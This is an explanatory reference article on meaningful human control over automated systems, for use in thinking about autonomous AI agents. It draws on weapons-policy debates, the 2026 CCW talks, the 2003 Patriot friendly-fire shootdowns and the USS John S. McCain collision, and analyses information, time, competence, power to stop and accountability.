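# What military automation accidents teach about meaningful human control over autonomous AI agents

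## What is meaningful human control, and what does a person need to exercise it?

Meaningful human control means that a person understands enough, and has enough time, skill and power, to decide what a system does and to answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners, philosophers and governments have argued over it since 2013. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and to AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

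Armed forces have the longest experience with the problem of meaningful human control. Since about 1980 they have operated air defences that can detect, track and fire at a target faster than a crew could by hand. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the most advanced naval system of its day, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and in 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. In each case people held formal authority over the weapon.

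Formal authority can amount to very little if the person who holds it cannot judge how to use it. Suppose an officer at a console sees a symbol labeled "hostile" and has ten seconds to approve or decline a launch. If the label is the only evidence on the screen, the officer cannot judge whether it is correct, and approving the launch adds no check on the software's conclusion.

### The basic terms

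Most people who work with automation exercise supervisory control, which means they set up, watch and occasionally correct an automated process instead of doing the work themselves. An airline pilot does this for most of a flight, entering an altitude and a heading into the autopilot, reading the instruments and taking over if something looks wrong.

A person can supervise a machine in two ways. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval, as when a missile battery tracks an aircraft but holds fire until an officer authorises the launch. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode, firing at an incoming missile unless a sailor intervenes. These terms describe whether a person must act to fire the weapon or to stop it, but not what that person knows.

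A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An intelligence officer might receive a list of forty buildings, ordered by the estimated likelihood that each holds weapons, and choose from it.

IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, and a civilian airliner does not carry the military codes.

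An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on the world with little step-by-step instruction. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a company's website may read the code, edit several files, run tests and publish the result. Developers can put a person in the loop by building in an approval request, where the agent pauses and asks the person to allow or refuse its next action.

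Two kinds of error recur in the accident reports. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume that all is well because it gives no warning, despite contrary evidence. Mode confusion is a false belief about which state or setting a machine is in, which leads the operator to expect it to behave differently than it does.

### From a campaign phrase to a philosophical account

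The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the weapons debate in April 2013, in *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy. The British government had given assurances that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 asked the government to explain what kind of control it meant and to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

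In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explain why human control must be "meaningful". Almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control. But a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really exercise control either. The word "meaningful" excludes both cases. Roff and Moyes list four elements of meaningful control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

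Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had by then examined the idea from the perspective of defence policy in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their version also requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. It adds that engineers must design and test the weapon, and instructors must train its users, so that control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre also warned that a definition is of little use for judging what autonomy changes if it implies that meaningful control has hardly ever existed in war. That warning still applies to every proposed definition, since soldiers have fired artillery and dropped bombs for a century with poor knowledge of what they would hit.

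None of this explained what control is. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to explain it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven broadened the mechanism so that it can also include machines, other people and the surrounding organisation. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

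Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. This means the system would have behaved differently if the facts had differed in a way that mattered to those people. Tracing requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who was in a position to understand both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold that person responsible for it.

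An anti-personnel mine is a simple test of the tracking condition because it has one sensor and one action. A soldier buries it to keep enemy infantry from crossing a field during a battle, but its pressure plate responds only to weight. An enemy scout will set it off, and so will a farmer, or a child ten years after the war. The mine fails the condition because its behaviour stays the same even if the facts that matter to the soldier change completely. A timer that disarmed it after thirty days would fix a small part of the failure, since the mine would then respond, crudely, to the likely end of the battle.

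Tracing may still hold. If the soldier knew how the mine worked, mapped its position and understood that he would have to answer for it, the explosion is traceable to him. If an aircraft scattered the mines and nobody kept a record, the explosion may not be traceable to anyone in particular. So someone can be responsible without anyone having control, which is roughly the situation that the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude.

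If a wire and a firing handle replace the pressure plate, a soldier can watch the path and set off the charge by hand. A person is now in the loop, and tracking becomes possible because the soldier can let the farmer pass. But suppose it is night, he can see only shapes, and headquarters has wrongly told him that all civilians have left the area. He fires and kills villagers. Even with a person in the loop, the weapon has again failed to respond to the fact that mattered, which is that the people on the path were civilians.

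The operator's position therefore matters less in the Delft account than it might seem. Having someone at the controls does not guarantee tracking, and a well-designed system could in principle satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it. The account's weak point is the phrase "relevant reasons". A designer, a commander, an operator and a military lawyer may have conflicting reasons, and the theory does not by itself settle whose should prevail or how an engineer would measure the system's response to them. *Meaningful human control* (Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) makes the theory somewhat more practical by deriving four properties for designers to aim at. One is that people's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority to control the system.

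### The American wording

United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise this judgment. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, so some of the same people helped shape both terms.

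Control still differs from judgment because it suggests that a person can influence the weapon while it operates. Judgment can end at launch. For example, a commander may decide that a munition suits a particular stretch of sea, launch it, and let it select the ship. The directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon.

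Critics can fairly object that a standard this flexible is hard to fail, but "meaningful" is no more precise. Some of the directive's detail is also more concrete than anything in the campaign literature. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek further input from the operator. Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

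The wording above is from the 2023 version of the directive, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon revised it in 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October but does not mention a new version of the directive.

### Where the law stands after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The experts' draft of May 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which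 combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

At the convention's review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it leaves open to regulation.

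The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are defensible, because states now have a mandate to draft an instrument, which they lacked before, but have not decided what legal force it will have.

Russia did the most to weaken the text. Stanciuc reports that it objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the room. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both, and neither was in the draft by half past three.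 Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Thöni's remark about "negotiate" supports that part of the account. Russia had already argued in a 2019 working paper that the term "meaningful human control" has no basis in law and politicises the talks.

The United States also opposes binding rules. At the conference it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. It largely prefers each state to set its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The directive is a control of this kind, which would fit that preference. Israel opposes binding rules too, and EU diplomats also counted Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among those resisting them.

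Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Estimates of support depend on what is counted. About 100 countries backed legally binding rules in a short time, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring group, counts 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts only states willing to negotiate from the experts' text. There are 76 of these, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. As a compromise, France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" that need not be a binding protocol.

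The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument in August, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, and before the November talks the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year. During the conference, it urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Its detailed position, which dates from 2021, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation, and require that people can supervise them and step in. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for a similar ban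 on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

Existing humanitarian law still applies to all of these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and take precautions. States have not agreed on what the person in charge of an autonomous weapon must know and be able to do, or on whether that person must approve each action or may set limits in advance.

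### Five conditions

Since neither the law nor the literature supplies an agreed test, the later sections use the following one. The list is this reference's own synthesis, and no treaty or military manual contains it in this form. A person has meaningful human control over a system to the extent that these five things hold:

1. The person has true information about the world (what the target is, who is near it) and about the machine's state (which mode it is in, what it will do next, how good its data are).
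2. The person has enough time to weigh that information before the action becomes irreversible.
3. The person has the competence to interpret it, which includes knowing how this machine tends to go wrong.
4. The person has the power to stop or change the action, meaning a working mechanism and also the authority to use it.
5. The person is answerable for the outcome and knew this beforehand.

Most of the list comes from earlier work. Roff and Moyes asked for accurate information, timely judgement and accountability, and Horowitz and Scharre asked for training. The directive's rules on system status and on switching functions off cover the machine's part of the first condition and the mechanical part of the fourth. Answerability is tracing as it applies to the person to whom an outcome is traced. Tracking is not on the list because it describes the whole arrangement of people and machines,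 but a supervisor needs the first four conditions to contribute to tracking.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. The soldier at the firing handle may have had all night to think, good training, a working handle and full knowledge that he would answer for the result, but a false report about the civilians was enough to deprive him of meaningful control.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake. The list sets no threshold, so it cannot be used to show that a given weapon is lawful or acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre's warning also applies to it, since few people in combat have ever met all five conditions in full. But after an accident in which somebody was formally in charge, the list helps identify what that person lacked. The conditions may also be split among several people. For example,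 one person may have the information, another the authority, and whoever pressed the button may be answerable.

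## How did Patriot missile crews come to shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army has used for air defence since the early 1980s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The military term for killing or shooting down one's own side is fratricide.

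### How a Patriot battery worked

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at consoles. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, an officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, which can order them to fire.

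When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows its movement as a "track". It compares the object's flight profile with stored criteria to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification. Both consoles show the classification as a symbol.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a human in the loop must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, and the system fires unless they stop it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear war,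 but that Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify an object.

The Army initially instructed Patriot crews not to use the system's automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. The crews used the automatic mode, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode.

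By 2003 the crew's remaining job was to check the computer's conclusion. They could look at the symbol and the identification friend or foe (IFF) result, open a page of further data on the track, ask the battalion, and stop a launch. Bertuccelli estimates that they had 10 to 60 seconds to do this.

Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. A crew following its orders would fire at an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile, so classifying targets correctly was critical.

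### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

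A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many such missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have.

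The IFF check failed on both sides. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure could also have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1.

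The crew also had no independent check, meaning evidence from a second source that did not share the first's data, sensors or assumptions. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

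The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but only in passing. The board's figure is more reliable because it comes from a dedicated investigation. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was also monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to fire early.

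The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The board describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile, although Bertuccelli notes a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense". Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

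### The F-16, 24 March

A day later, on Monday 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Some accounts date the incident to 25 March, but Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that Central Command said on that Tuesday that it had happened on Monday.

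It is unclear what the Patriot console showed, how long the crew had to respond, or whether anyone was watching it. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but no official finding confirms this.

The pilot had a radar warning but no reliable way to tell whose radar had caused it. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who says that other pilots in the same position called the airborne control planes and asked them to get the battery to break its lock. These calls suggest that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft more often than the two shootdowns indicate.

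### The F/A-18, 2 April

Soldiers in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 already knew that their screens could show tracks of missiles that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with them in Kuwait before the invasion, describes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) how a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the command post and shouted at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A Raytheon trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. According to an Army briefing that briefly appeared online, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

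After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers in standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident. But they all used the same kind of Patriot radar and software, so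 their agreement was not an independent check.

According to Riggs' unnamed Army sources, the second battery's screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The crew had seconds before the predicted impact. Another page of track data would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check it.

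Accounts differ on the order that led to the launch. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the tactical director in charge there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. In 2004, Riggs' sources had described the same order and an automated launch, and Hawley's team read the boards' documents for its own assessment. The best reading is that a person removed the last barrier to launch and the system, in automatic mode, then fired without a separate human decision. Central Command's version describes the order by its effect. If Hawley is also right that the director meant only to prepare, this was a case of mode confusion.

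The sources also disagree about what the radar detected. Central Command says the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the jet instead. The disagreement may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

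White's flight leader survived a similar error. His jet's symbol also changed to a missile's on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That battery had orders to launch, Riggs' sources said, but its officers took time to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were further from the front.

An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

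### What two out of eleven means

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Army researchers called this 18% rate of friendly fire unacceptable.

The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements in which the target was friendly. It leaves out every aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone, so it doesn't measure how likely a crew was to fire at a friendly aircraft it saw. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), and Patriot crews shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties (0.005%). With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the rate per sighting is even lower.

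The share of engagements against friendly aircraft was so high partly because real targets were rare. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the crews had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 out of 202, or about 1%, even though the crews would have been no better at recognising aircraft.

The rate per sortie can mislead in the other direction, because it counts only mistakes that ended in a shootdown. It leaves out the F-16, the radar locks that pilots talked their way out of, and the false tracks that crews recognised in time. It also does not show whether the risk was worth taking. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so any aircraft a crew shot down had to be friendly.

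### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

The team began its explanation with what it called undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Over 25 years of upgrades, the operator's job gradually changed from running an engagement to supervising one, while training and procedures stayed much the same.

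The second problem was training. Crews practised fixed drills until they performed them smoothly, and the Army took this as evidence that they were ready for combat. An Army board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the consoles. Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias, which laboratory experiments have also found, but that the Army had taught it to them. The culture around Patriot encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

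The third and most damaging part of the diagnosis is that the Army had evidence of the problem before the war. Field tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the Army did not incorporate the warnings into its training or tactics. It assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. An updated version appeared in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Hawley says a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. This is his own recollection and it favours him, and he concedes that his field can predict the kinds of error far better than their number or timing. But the British board separately criticised the emphasis on firing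 quickly and trusting the system, and found that training had neglected false alarms.

His diagnosis fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A more expert crew might have been more suspicious of the symbol on 23 March, but would still have had no IFF reply and no proper link to headquarters. Crews also had a reason to fire early, because in 1991 a Patriot battery had failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators traced that failure to a timing error in the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the case to argue that software procurement helps explain military accidents.

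### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share data well enough, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

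The task force still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth probably succeeded. Some scepticism is reasonable, because the Army had claimed 45 interceptions in 1991 and later cut that to 24, while a congressional investigation found good evidence for no more than four. Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003) reports that the 2003 claim has better support from other sensors, although not every Patriot recorder was working during the nine engagements.

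If Patriot's success was real, switching off the automation would have had a drawback. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also asked for a fix to Mode 4 and for safe return corridors for aircraft. The corridors would reduce the risk without requiring crews to make better judgements in the same few seconds.

### What changed afterwards

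The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

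The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that the Army then added satellite radio to battalion command posts and improved its software for identifying and classifying objects. A new setting called Weapon Safe replaced the practice of leaving launchers in standby. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that it requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. The Army also tried out a larger battalion control centre, similar in concept to the one on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because two people in a van were no longer enough. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

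Training changed less. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wrote that a decision to shoot should come from conscious problem solving, and that merely going along with the machine's recommendation did not count. This standard is close to meaningful human control. But when the Army tested new software that year, the test crews had not met their training goals, and errors like those of 2003 were still frequent.

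Hawley's team later worked with the Army's air defence school on a trial course built around expert instructors and deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific skills with feedback. The trial went well, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. But there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews still made similar errors in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is officially in.

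### The five conditions in the two shootdowns

The crews came closest to meeting the fourth condition, the power to stop. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have declined to fire, and on 2 April the tactical director could have left the launchers in standby. But the effect of his order to ready them depended on a setting at other people's consoles. If Hawley's account is right, the director started an engagement without knowing it, so he could have prevented the launch but did not control it.

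Accountability was weaker than it looked because officers were formally responsible for each launch, but many of the causes lay with the people who had set the classification criteria, planned the air routes or designed the training. Testers knew that the computer misclassified tracks but gave little or no warning to the soldiers who would have to answer for a launch. It is hard to trace either shootdown to one person who both understood the fault and expected to answer for it.

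Both crews had little time, but how much they needed depended on what information they could get. A minute might have been enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado if they had had a direct link to headquarters. The crew that fired on White's jet needed only enough time to look up the track's speed, but the automatic launch left them none.

Neither crew had correct information about the target. In the second case, the tactical director probably also did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode.

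Competence may have made the clearest difference, judging by what Riggs' sources said happened the day after White's death. Fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had fired on him, while it was out of contact with the command post. Its officers had the authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the display. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers had less outside information than the night before, but they now knew how the system could go wrong. Holding fire was also a risk, because any real missile among the fifteen would have got through.

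## What happens when operators are wrong about what the machine is doing?

The order to ready the launchers in the second Patriot shootdown was probably a mode error, which is an action that suits one setting of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. Mode confusion is the false belief about the setting that leads to the error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The person has to lose track of the setting, and the machine has to respond differently to the same input in different settings. An ordinary doorbell cannot cause a mode error, because pressing the button always has the same effect.

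Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the problem among airline pilots for NASA and refined their account in 1995. They argue that each extra mode in flexible automation gives pilots another way to do the job, but also requires them to know how it works, when to choose it and whether it is active. These demands grow when the machine also changes mode by itself. For example, an autopilot set to climb to 10,000 feet switches to holding that height when the aircraft reaches it, and a pilot who does not notice the change may misjudge what the next input will do.

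The number of possible states also rises much faster than the number of settings. If a crew can steer a ship from five stations, in either of two modes, with two propellers either linked or independent, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible states. One more two-way setting would double that to 40.

Mode confusion, in the broad sense used here, covers three false beliefs:

- **About the mode.** The operator is wrong about the rules by which the machine responds to an input, as the Patriot director probably was.
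- **About the configuration.** The operator is wrong about how the machine's parts are connected, calibrated or aligned. A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms when empty is in the right mode, but every reading is wrong by the same amount.
- **About who holds control.** The operator is wrong about whose inputs count. Two pilots may each think that the other is flying.

Operators can easily mistake these errors for one another, or for a breakdown. For example, a steering wheel that has no effect feels the same whether the rudder has failed or another station has control.

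### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The McCain was an American destroyer based in Japan. In 2016 the Navy replaced its traditional steering controls with a system built around touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019. They report that sailors could control the ship from four places on the bridge and from a backup station at the stern. The new system raised 63 alerts in August 2017. Most concerned the steering, and the crew resolved most of them quickly. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system's automated functions.

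At about 4:35 a.m. on 21 August, as the ship approached the crowded Singapore Strait, there was another false alarm. Sanchez ordered the steering into backup manual mode, which gave him more direct control. In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering between them. Backup manual mode dropped this requirement so that another station could take over alone if, for example, an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez knew which mode he had chosen but did not know that it made an accidental transfer easier.

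At about 5:19, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain, Sanchez, ordered the controls split between two sailors. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to manage course and speed together, and had steered the ship alone only six times before. Sanchez left him the wheel and gave the throttles to Dontrius Mitchell at a neighbouring station called the lee helm. The crew had rarely practised this change, and during it the steering also moved to the lee helm. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor all denied touching anything that could have moved it, and nobody has established exactly how it happened. Investigators ruled out a malfunction because they found none in the system's logs.

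Bordeaux turned the wheel slightly each way to check that he had control, but the ship did not respond. At 5:20:39 he called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that the steering was available throughout. It was responding to the lee helm, where Mitchell did not know he had control of it. Both men's screens showed which station had control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type.

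The ship then began to drift left, which made a steering failure look more likely. Bordeaux had been holding the rudders 1 to 4 degrees to the right to offset the current, according to The Diplomat (2017). Sailors were supposed to match the two stations' rudder settings before a transfer, but nobody had. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudders returned to the centre and the current pushed the ship left.

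The throttles caused a much sharper turn. The McCain had two propellers on separate shafts. While the helm controlled both, their throttle sliders were linked, so moving one moved the other. A petty officer had to transfer the shafts to the lee helm one at a time, and he had transferred only the port (left) shaft when Bordeaux's call interrupted him. A sailor later transferred the starboard shaft too, but by then the controls were no longer linked. Mitchell remembered ticking the box to relink them, but the investigators found they had stayed separate. When ProPublica's staff reconstructed the screens, they found that the box was undocumented.

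As the McCain approached a tanker, the Alnic MC, an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. Mitchell moved the control, but only the port propeller slowed. The starboard propeller kept turning fast enough for about 20 knots and turned the ship more than 45 degrees to the left in 79 seconds.

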